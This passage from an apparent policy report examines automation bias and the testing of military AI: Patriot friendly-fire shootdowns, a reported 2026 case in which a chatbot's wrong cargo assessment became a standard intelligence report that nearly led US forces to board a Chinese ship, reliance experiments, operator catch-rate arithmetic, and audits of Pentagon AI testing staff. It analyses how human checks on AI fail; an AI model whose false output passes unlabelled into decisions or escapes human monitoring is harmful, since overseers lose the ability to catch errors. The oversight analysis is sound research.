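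The base-rate problem applies here too. With only nine real targets, 2 of the 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, even though two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,500, which would look excellent in a test report. The board estimated that about 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur.

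The same arithmetic applies to the transponders. If they had failed on 1 per cent of sorties (an invented figure), there would have been 410 friendly flights that sent no reply and 9 hostile missiles, or about 46 such flights for each missile. A missing reply would then have been weak evidence of an enemy, and the crew would have had to rely almost entirely on the flight profile, for which the criteria were very broad.

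The Defense Science Board noted that the transponders' Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had mustered enough support to fix it. Training had also neglected the skills that crews needed when the automation was wrong. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied".

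Ordinary trials would probably not have exposed the danger. At a rate of 1 shootdown in 20,500 sorties, a test with 299 friendly flights would have had about a 1.4 per cent chance of producing one. A few runs might have been enough if testers had thought to simulate an aircraft with a dead transponder descending towards a battery that had lost its data links, and had watched what the crew did.

People also misidentified targets without relying on Patriot. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The U.S. Army reports that nobody was hurt.

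### Which lessons carry over to learned components

CNAS (2017), a report from a Washington research institute, draws lessons from Patriot for more advanced autonomous systems. Some of these lessons transfer easily. A crew that sees only a symbol cannot tell a well-supported classification from a borderline one, whether it came from written rules or trained parameters. A crew that has never practised with false alarms will be slow to recognise one. With either kind of software, 41,000 friendly sorties lower the share of alarms that are correct.

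The British board could identify the software's criteria as too broad and recommend what they should have reflected. A programmer could then narrow them and calculate whether a descending Tornado still matched. If a learned classifier had made the same mistake, the repair would have been different because engineers would have had no criteria to narrow. They would have needed to add examples of descending aircraft, retrain the classifier and test it for new errors, including missed anti-radiation missiles.

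Learned components also differ from Patriot in how predictable their errors are. Anyone with Patriot's criteria and the Tornado's flight data could have worked out beforehand that the data would match the criteria, so the engineers could have predicted the error even though the crew could not. With a learned component, the engineers may not be able to predict such an error either, so the crew's training can't include a full list of the situations in which to be suspicious.

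A learned classifier could show a confidence score next to the symbol, but the tests on cloudy satellite images showed that the score can stay high when the label is wrong.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. But it also recognised that Patriot had been largely automatic because people would be too slow to approve every launch under a heavy missile attack. The Army said it had made changes to hardware, software and tactics after the war.

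### The intelligence report about a Chinese ship

A case from 2026 involves a language model, but the public evidence is much thinner. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, then called off the operation when officials discovered that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

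Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives more of CNN's account. The report began with information about the ship's manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst asked a chatbot to examine this information. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the officials who received it treated it like any other.

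CNN relied on anonymous sources, and not every part of the story has the same support.

| Claim | Support in CNN's reporting |
|---|---|
| US forces moved towards intercepting the ship because of the report | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
| AI has produced similar false information elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |
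| Younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny | Several sources |
| What the ship was carrying | CNN could not determine this |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system | CNN could not determine this |

Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request from AFP, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

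Three Democratic senators have asked the responsible inspectors general (internal watchdogs) to investigate CNN's account. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning false information that a model presents as fact. The letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. Gulf News notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. These claims remain allegations, although four sources for the central claim in CNN's account make it more credible than a single leak would be.

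If the account is accurate, the second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Because the chatbot's answer was in the format of an ordinary intelligence report, the officials who received it had no reason to apply the checks they might have applied to an answer they knew came from a chatbot. People can't calibrate their reliance on a machine if they don't know they are relying on one. Adding a line that stated which parts AI had produced, and attaching the original manifest, would have taken the analyst perhaps a minute.

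It is less clear that AI made such a mistake more likely. Analysts misread cargo lists long before chatbots existed. To find out, the inspectors general would need to know how many reports the command issued with and without AI, and how many of each were wrong. The sources' strongest complaint may be about speed. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster. Officials also described a patchwork of tools and rules, with no single standard for verifying AI output (also reported in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*).

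### What experiments show about reliance

Experiments can provide a comparison that accidents lack, because researchers know which recommendations were wrong and can give different people different aids. An early study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested students in a simple simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right and announced events that needed a response. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it roughly 65 per cent of the time, even though other, always accurate instruments contradicted it.

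Many of the students did not use the independent information in front of them, which suggests that adding another display may not fix automation bias. But they were undergraduates with little training and nothing at stake. A professional crew might check its instruments more carefully, though it might also have more to do at once.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with or without advice. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system. The researchers also varied how they described the adviser, including how thoroughly it had been tested.

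People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject an algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their competence. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and the description of the aid.

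If the same curve holds for soldiers, a one-hour introduction to a new recogniser could do harm, because a wary conscript might come to trust the recogniser without learning where it fails. The pattern would also fit what CNN's sources believe about younger analysts, who may use chatbots every day without having studied their errors. But the researchers assigned advice at random and could not do the same with people's experience of AI. People who know more about AI may also differ in education or in patience with puzzles, so the curve is weaker evidence about the effects of training than about the effects of the advice. An army could test the effect of training on its own troops by randomly assigning them to short or long courses and counting the errors they catch afterwards.

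Serving officers may differ from the general public because they have learned to weigh risks to their troops and the mission. In a survey experiment described in *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2023), Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, asked officers studying at the Army and Naval war colleges how far they would trust and support hypothetical AI-enabled weapons with varying characteristics. Trust depended on a combination of technical features, expected effectiveness and oversight. Officers could also support the use of a technology they did not trust.

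A senior officer who doubts a system but expects an adversary to adopt one may order its use anyway, and junior operators may take the order as a sign that it works. The survey can show what officers say they would trust, which is useful for designing approval rules, but not whether they would notice a wrong label during a night shift. To find that out, researchers have to measure how many errors they catch.

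### How many errors an operator catches

Suppose a recogniser makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An operator who catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves 10. One who catches 20 per cent leaves 40. With N for the number of recommendations, e for the machine's error rate and c for the catch rate, the number of errors that get through is

N · e · (1 − c)

The machine is 95 per cent accurate in both cases, but the second operator lets through four times as many errors. An operator who followed wrong advice 65 per cent of the time, as those students did, would let through 32 or 33 of the 50 errors.

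The catch rate alone is not enough to judge an operator, because an operator who rejects every recommendation will catch every error. If the first operator also rejects 10 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, the unit loses 95 real targets to avoid 40 mistakes. That may be acceptable when the recommendations are strikes near a town, but for a Patriot crew under attack, each wrongly rejected alarm could be a missile that gets through.

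The time available for each check affects the catch rate most directly. US forces reportedly generated roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If a careful check takes 10 minutes, 1,000 checks take about 167 hours, which would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts. With five reviewers, the army would have to wait longer, skip some checks or do them all less carefully.

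Training can raise the catch rate if it includes errors by the system. At a normal rate of 1 error in 20 recommendations, operators get some practice on the job, but with a better system that errs once in 1,000, they may not see an error for weeks. Instructors can plant known errors in exercises, as airport security managers do with images of weapons in baggage scanners. They can also use the planted errors to measure the catch rate. By the trial formula from the theory section, an operator who catches 14 out of 14 has shown a catch rate of at least 80 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This figure would be somewhat optimistic, since operators probably pay more attention in an exercise than on an ordinary night.

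Independent information helps if it can be right when the machine is wrong. Adding a thermal camera could reveal that a "tank" has a cold engine and a wooden hull. A second officer looking at the same box on the same screen adds less. If three people each catch 80 per cent of the machine's errors, together they miss only 0.8 per cent (0.2³) when their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent when they always miss the same errors. The three groups that mistook the Navy jet for a missile may have been closer to sharing the same mistakes than to making independent ones.

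An update that reduces a machine's errors can also lower the share of them that the crew catches. Suppose a recogniser makes 50 errors, all of a kind the crew has learned to spot, and the crew catches 80 per cent of them, so 10 get through. Engineers then retrain the recogniser, and it makes 30 errors, 10 of the old kind and 20 of a new kind. If the crew still catches 80 per cent of the old kind but only 20 per cent of the new, 2 old errors and 16 new ones get through, 18 in all. The crew would let through almost twice as many errors as before, although the machine's test report would show a clear improvement.

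### Whether a human check makes up for an unpredictable system

Many people regard an operator's approval as the main safeguard against unpredictable machines. Directive 3000.09 is partly based on this idea, since it exempts weapons from senior review if an operator always selects the targets.

The Chinese ship is probably the best recent case in favour of human review. If CNN's sources are right, people found the mistake before anyone boarded the vessel because the military had hours or days to check, rather than a minute. The Tornado case also offers some support, because a crew with more time and better information might have held fire. People can use knowledge the software lacks, such as that friendly aircraft are due home.

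A human was in the loop when the Patriot fired at the Tornado. The crew had a minute to decide, and everything they could see, including the symbol on their display and the lack of a transponder signal, was consistent with the system's classification. One of CNN's sources, who knew the military's policies, complained that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

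An unpredictable system also makes the operator's check less effective. Suppose the operator has time to examine 250 of the 1,000 recommendations closely and only glances at the other 750, catching 90 per cent of the errors in the first group and 10 per cent in the second. If nobody knows where the recogniser tends to fail, the 250 will contain about a quarter of the 50 errors, and the operator will catch around 15 and miss around 35.

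Now suppose tests have shown that 40 of the 50 errors concern trucks filmed at dusk, and that such trucks account for 250 recommendations. The operator examines those 250, catches 36 of the 40 errors among them and 1 of the 10 elsewhere, and misses the other 13. The only change is that the tests identified in advance where the machine fails, since its accuracy and the operator's effort are the same as before.

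Human judgement can't replace the testing that makes a system predictable, because the operator needs the test results to decide what to check. The claim is stronger for slow decisions with independent sources, such as whether to board a ship, than for fast ones in which the crew has little information beyond the screen. Slowing down the fast decisions can also be dangerous. If the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited for the software to reclassify it might have been killed.

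## Audits and staffing records

Someone has to check a learned system after each retraining, for example to see whether an image recogniser still fails on trucks filmed at dusk. Audits and personnel records are the main evidence on whether armed forces employ enough people for this work. They list posts, vacancies and overdue tasks, but show little about how well any particular system performs.

### The people an update needs

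Keeping the vehicle recogniser up to date takes at least seven kinds of worker.

| Job | Work on the recogniser | Can the army contract it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Chooses footage from flights and sends it to the rear | Partly, but crews at the front make many of the choices |
| Labeller | Draws and names the boxes on each frame | Yes, with security clearance |
| Machine-learning engineer | Retrains the model and fits it to the drone's computer | Yes |
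| Tester | Compares the old and new versions and looks for regressions | Yes, but not to the firm that trained the model |
| Security specialist | Protects the training data and parameter files | Partly |
| Weapons lawyer | Decides whether the old legal opinion covers the new version | Advice only |
| Operator | Uses the labels, corrects them and reports failures | No, at least for weapons |

The army has to keep the decision to field a new version, because a contractor can't take responsibility for the use of force. Contractors already do much of the other work. In the Navy's mine-hunting project, for example, outside teams build the models and companies supply the tools for retraining them.

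Giving one firm too many of these jobs is risky. If the same company labels the test images, trains the model and tests it, a single misunderstanding about fuel trucks can pass through all three steps unnoticed. US law generally keeps the builder's employees out of operational testing for major weapons. The army also needs a few engineers who could retrain the recogniser themselves, or it will have nobody who can judge the supplier's work.

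It also matters who keeps the test results. In 2025 the Pentagon stopped a support contract with the contractor that ran its operational testing office's test database. This disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Testers who lose the old version's results can't look for regressions until they have run the old version again.

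Pentagon offices could learn from one another which contract terms prevent such problems. But in a separate GAO review of AI purchasing, officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies said they were not prepared to collect such lessons, including contract terms on data rights and testing, because their policies didn't require it.

### How the workload grows with the pace of updates

Suppose an army has ten learned models, and retesting one of them after an update takes five staff-days. With m for the number of models, u for updates per model per year, d for staff-days per update and 220 working days in a year, the number of full-time testers is

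m · u · d / 220

rounded up to a whole person.

| Updates per model | Staff-days of retesting a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 200 | 1 |
| Monthly | 600 | 3 |
| Weekly | 2,600 | 12 |

This is a minimum. If one update in five fails its first test and needs a second, monthly updates require 4 testers and weekly updates require 15. The work also arrives unevenly. When the first snow falls, all ten models may need an update at once, which would take 50 staff-days to retest. Three testers are enough on average, but they would need 17 working days to finish that work.

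Labelling can require far more people than testing. In the winter update described earlier, two analysts each labelled every frame from an hour of clips, which took 300 hours, or 37.5 eight-hour days. At that rate, monthly updates of ten models would need 21 full-time labellers alongside the three testers. A staffing plan limited to engineers and data scientists would omit most of this workforce.

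Automation can greatly reduce the work of retesting. If software cut retesting from five staff-days to one, three testers could handle weekly updates. But people would still have to add new cases, such as snow-covered buses, to the automated tests.

### An AI workforce that the Pentagon can't count

The Pentagon would need to know who works on AI before it could compare such an estimate with its actual staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify these people or the posts that require AI skills. It had defined AI work roles, with the tasks and skills for each, but had not entered them in its personnel systems or developed a programme to qualify people for them. It also had not made anyone responsible for finishing this work or set a timeline for it.

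GAO recommended assigning the responsibility, setting a timeline and making the Pentagon's personnel plan consistent with its other strategies. The Pentagon partially agreed. In August 2024 it sent a plan to code the work roles by September 2026 and finish its work on the first recommendation by the end of March 2027. It said it needed more money to code the roles. By September 2025 it had sent nothing further, and GAO listed two recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed.

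The two recommendations were still open in October 2026, when GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov. The date for coding the roles had already passed. The Pentagon may have done some of the coding without GAO closing the recommendation, but there is no public count of the workforce.

Without a count of the people who retrain models, it is hard to tell how the job losses of 2025 affected them. According to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026), the Pentagon shed more than 78,000 civilian employees that year, about 10 per cent, partly by encouraging people to resign, and did not consistently analyse the effects. People who can retrain a model usually find other work easily, so more than a tenth of them may have left, but managers may also have protected their posts. The Pentagon would struggle to find out which happened without codes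 in its personnel systems that identify these staff.

It would have the same trouble measuring the results of NSPM-11's order to recruit technical AI staff, because it couldn't show how many testers it had gained without knowing how many it had at the start.

### What ten officials told GAO

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, published 14 October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how the Pentagon looks after its AI systems. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach is also meant to speed adoption by giving people confidence in the systems.

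The Pentagon's approach to Responsible AI rests on ethical principles from 2020, six tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. Its January 2026 strategy added that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and made model objectivity a primary purchasing criterion. Neither addition would help a tester decide whether a retrained recogniser is good enough.

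By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI. Officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten components, such as military services and defence agencies, between 12 June and 14 August 2025, and asked each about one use. These uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

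| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Match between the system's requirements and the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said that no requirements matched |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Sharing of tools and good practice | 6 said it would help them apply the tenets |

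All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. This is a minimal standard, but meeting it suggests that they did not ignore the guidance altogether.

The three "don't know" answers are the most relevant to retraining, because a unit that doesn't monitor its recogniser won't notice that it needs an update. But the answers may not reflect neglect. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in an NPR report republished by KJZZ that some of the projects were at an early stage. The person who answered may also not have been the one planning the monitoring. The survey was done a year before the Pentagon's software instruction made continuous monitoring of AI performance mandatory, so the answers might be different today.

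Six offices said they had identified risks. Every learned component fails under some conditions, and testing is meant to find them, so the four offices that had identified none may be more worrying, unless their systems do something harmless or had barely begun.

Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a department instruction, so an office whose requirements don't match them has not necessarily broken a rule.

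GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common these problems are across the department. If 3 of 10 randomly chosen projects gave this answer, the share among all 378 could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about 25 to 247 projects. The ten uses weren't a random sample, so even this wide range doesn't strictly apply.

Ten answers can still disprove a general claim. If the Pentagon said that every office developing AI knows how its system will be monitored, three counterexamples would show that this was false in the summer of 2025. The answers can also be used to design a larger survey, which should cover the people who run the systems as well as headquarters.

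### Three people in a division of ten

The Responsible AI Division, part of the Pentagon's AI office, helps the rest of the department apply its responsible AI tenets. According to GAO, the division received authority for ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026, four years after the plan was issued.

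If the three employees had each spent all 220 working days in a year on the 378 reported uses, each use would have received less than two days of work. A full division could have given each nearly six. The division doesn't retest models, because the components are responsible for applying the tenets to their own systems. Its vacancies are therefore weak evidence of how many testers the Army or Navy has. The vacancies matter because officials in the components told GAO that better access to people who know the guidance would help them follow it.

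The count of unfinished efforts is harder to interpret because the lines of effort differ greatly in size. One of the first that officials completed was for components to designate or hire people to lead Responsible AI work, which is far easier than developing a good test tool. If the 35 completed efforts were mainly the easy ones, less than 55 per cent of the planned work was done.

The division also set up a council where components could discuss problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division's staff were busy with guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. According to ExecutiveGov, one such problem is that offices interpret the guidance differently. When GAO reported, the council still had no charter stating its responsibilities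 or how often it must meet.

This apparently small bureaucratic failure is a plausible result of leaving seven of ten posts empty. Three people who have to write urgent guidance will stop organising meetings, and that affects even fully staffed offices.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had implemented neither by 22 October. Officials had also told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the AI office was being reorganised. That reorganisation followed a decision in August 2025 to have the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The Pentagon may hire once the reorganisation is finished, but its agreement with GAO is not evidence that it will.

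### The cuts to the operational testing office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) matters more for weapons. Congress created it in 1983 to give the defence secretary and lawmakers an independent judgement on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 allows its director to require more tests after a change to an autonomous weapon.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end its contractor support within seven days. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review, which found functions that were redundant, non-essential or not required by law, and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

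Most of that saving can't have come from the civilian jobs. The order removed 96 authorised posts, which would have cost $24 million a year if each cost $250,000, a generous guess. If the estimate is sound, over 90 per cent of the saving must come from contractors and other spending, which would make the end of contractor support the larger change.

Accounts of the cut differ because they use different staff counts. GAO used authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, or by 76 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that only 106 of the 126 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) had earlier given a total staff of 94, including 82 civilians, and quoted an official who described the cut as more than 50 per cent. This is consistent with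 a cut from 94 people to 45, which is 52 per cent.

The office has since recovered some posts. GAO gives the following figures for authorised civilian posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
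| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns add up to 30 and 45. The first adds up to only 89, so 37 of the original 126 posts were in areas that the table doesn't list. By January, cyber assessment had regained almost all of its former posts, while land warfare had a quarter of its former posts. The land warfare staff would probably be responsible for an army's loitering munition.

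Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office also closed two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by its name, that directorate was the natural one to work out how to test learned components, though other staff may have taken over that work.

The senior civilians who served as deputy directors, and who had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services, also lost their posts. Rank matters when a tester has to tell a general that the new version of a model is worse than the old one. Lower-ranking officers who assess individual programmes now fill in as deputies alongside their own work, and the director told GAO that he wants to turn the deputy roles into senior supervisory posts.

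### Critics of the cuts and the evidence of harm

Critics argue that the office can no longer do what the law requires. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the government watchdog POGO, points out that the order removed both employees and the contractors who had filled gaps in the staff's expertise. In a letter of 12 August 2026, members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and complained that he had provided no analysis to justify them (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

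Congress had already responded with section 904 of the defence act for 2026, which requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. Lawmakers also asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The Pentagon had not submitted it by May 2026.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff who assess programmes said they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters for drones whose links an enemy will try to jam. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made work on classified programmes harder.

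The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left because testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The cuts therefore don't explain the whole fall, and nobody has published how many programmes left for each reason.

Each person has more work, even with the shorter list of programmes. The office had about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the order, 5.8 in June 2025 and 3.8 after the partial recovery. These ratios are a rough measure of workload because the posts include administrators and one large missile programme may take more work than ten small ones.

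Fast-track programmes are the most likely to escape oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets a programme skip some of the usual steps, and by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list. The office's staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. Programmes with learned components also have good reasons to choose it even if they aren't trying to avoid testing, because a fast route suits software that changes every month.

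No public data measure how the cuts have affected weapons. Defense News notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of troops receiving a system with an undetected problem. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because an office with fewer testers will also find fewer problems. Staff who have lost colleagues also have a reason to stress how much harder the work has become, which weakens their testimony. The two months of disrupted access to data and the late report to Congress don't depend on anyone's opinion.

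An outsider could look for an effect by comparing how many faults the office documented per programme before and after May 2025, although a fall might mean either better weapons or less testing. The obvious source would be the office's unclassified annual reports, but the Pentagon had removed all of them from the office's website by 31 July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

### New career fields and a proposed command

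In December 2025 the US Army also created a specialty, 49B, for officers in AI and machine learning. Applications to transfer opened in January 2026, and the officers selected receive graduate-level training and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems.

A career field could supply the in-house experts who judge a contractor's work. It also lets people stay in the same line of work from one posting to the next, whereas an infantry officer who learns to retrain models during a two-year assignment may never do it again. But training takes time, so the first group will contribute little to the next few winters' updates, and officers won't spend their days labelling trucks in images.

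Robotics is to get its own jobs as well. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the Pentagon's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the main dates from a memorandum of 30 November:

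- by 4 December 2026, direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers;
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability.

The memorandum describes the command's mission as rapidly building and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems. "Sustaining" could include retraining and retesting their software, but none of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testers or labellers. Because an instruction to create career fields does not by itself fill posts, the useful figures will be how many posts each service creates, how many it fills, and how many involve maintaining systems rather than flying them.

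The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed something similar. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that the committee's version of the annual defence bill would create a robotics command under a four-star general. A new combatant command of this kind needs authority from Congress, although the Agincourt memorandum adds that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no law.

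By early December there was still no final defence act to settle the matter. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), dated 17 November, says the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint bill before control of Congress changed hands. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests the bill may not back the command. If Congress leaves the command out, the Pentagon could still create the career fields, since the services already decide which specialties they need.

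### Skills shortages in Britain and China

Britain has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, published in January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee found weaknesses in the defence ministry's digital infrastructure, data management and AI skills. The committee thought the ministry still tended to treat AI as a novelty, despite official statements about its importance.

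The committee relied largely on evidence from witnesses, so its report can't be compared directly with GAO's count of vacancies, but it suggests that the American shortages have causes beyond the decisions of one defence secretary. Companies in both countries pay AI engineers far more than a ministry can, and a new recruit may wait months for a security clearance before seeing any military data.

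Chinese specialists have also described shortages. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. These specialists saw obstacles in data, sensors, communications and testing, and some doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has much less combat footage for training and testing AI systems than Ukraine or Russia.

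Those articles are useful evidence because their writers had little reason to make their own side look weak to foreigners. But the writers may have exaggerated to win funding, and most of the articles are too old to reflect the progress Chinese AI companies have made since.

Chinese military newspapers have also complained for about a decade about the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their orders, decide on a course of action, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Commanders who used decision-support software to make up for such officers would still need them to notice when the software is wrong, and an officer who can't judge a situation unaided is poorly placed to do that.

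## The dispute over how much proof to require before use

An army that can't test every new version of a learned component has four options. It can field the version and correct it later, wait until independent testers have finished, use it only where a mistake would do little harm, or refuse to let it choose targets. Each option has serious advocates, who disagree partly about facts and partly about morality.

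### Field early and learn from use

The main official case for speed is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Four of his orders affect vetting:

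- Troops should get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not statutory. Hegseth names testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed.
- Seven priority projects, including Agent Network, must give a first demonstration within six months.
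- The Pentagon's AI office must measure how quickly these projects deploy their systems. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how these affect missions, and later funding will depend mainly on use and effect.

Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so on a literal reading the board might waive even the senior review of autonomous weapons. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, and the strategy doesn't explain how the board's waiver power relates to it.

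Hegseth wants to replace long preparation with continuous experiments in the field. Operators would get a system early, engineers would collect their feedback within days, and updates would go out faster than the enemy can adapt. A good argument for this is that a unit already flying an imperfect winter recogniser can film what the enemy puts over its trucks in January, which laboratory testers would have to guess in advance. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) describes new radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. It concludes that test reports can't define trust and that the operator who has to rely on a tool should define it.

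Delaying use can also lead to deaths. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, credits an AI tool with saving many aircraft during the war with Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). This is one commander's assessment, not a comparison of losses with and without the tool. At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael gave two further examples of what the Pentagon wants: autonomous mine-hunting for the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that could hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

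Suppose a new counter-drone recogniser would save two soldiers a week, and testing it takes six weeks. Waiting costs 12 lives. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that testing would find, and that would otherwise kill 50 people before anyone noticed it. Fielding at once then costs 5 lives on average, so the army shouldn't wait. If the chance of such a fault is 30 per cent, the cost is 15 lives, and it should. With q for the chance of a serious fault, H for the deaths it would cause, w for the weeks of testing and L for the lives saved per week, testing first is better when

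q · H > w · L

In his sentence about risk, Hegseth effectively claims that the right-hand side is larger, whether the system is an office chatbot or a munition. Michael was more careful at the hearing, saying that autonomous systems carry different levels of risk and that policy has to account for those differences.

Critics reply that an army learns from use only if somebody records the errors. Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. The strategy's measures don't explicitly include an error rate, so a team could score well with a fast, popular tool that is often wrong. Without error records, the army also can't estimate q, so it can't know whether it was right to skip the test.

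The AI office could fix this without slowing anything down by counting errors as part of a system's effect on missions. There is little evidence so far for judging the approach. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status.

### AI that acts while people watch

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how its forces choose targets but did not announce it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg reviewed the document. A new chapter on the future says that a human initiates actions in present systems, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

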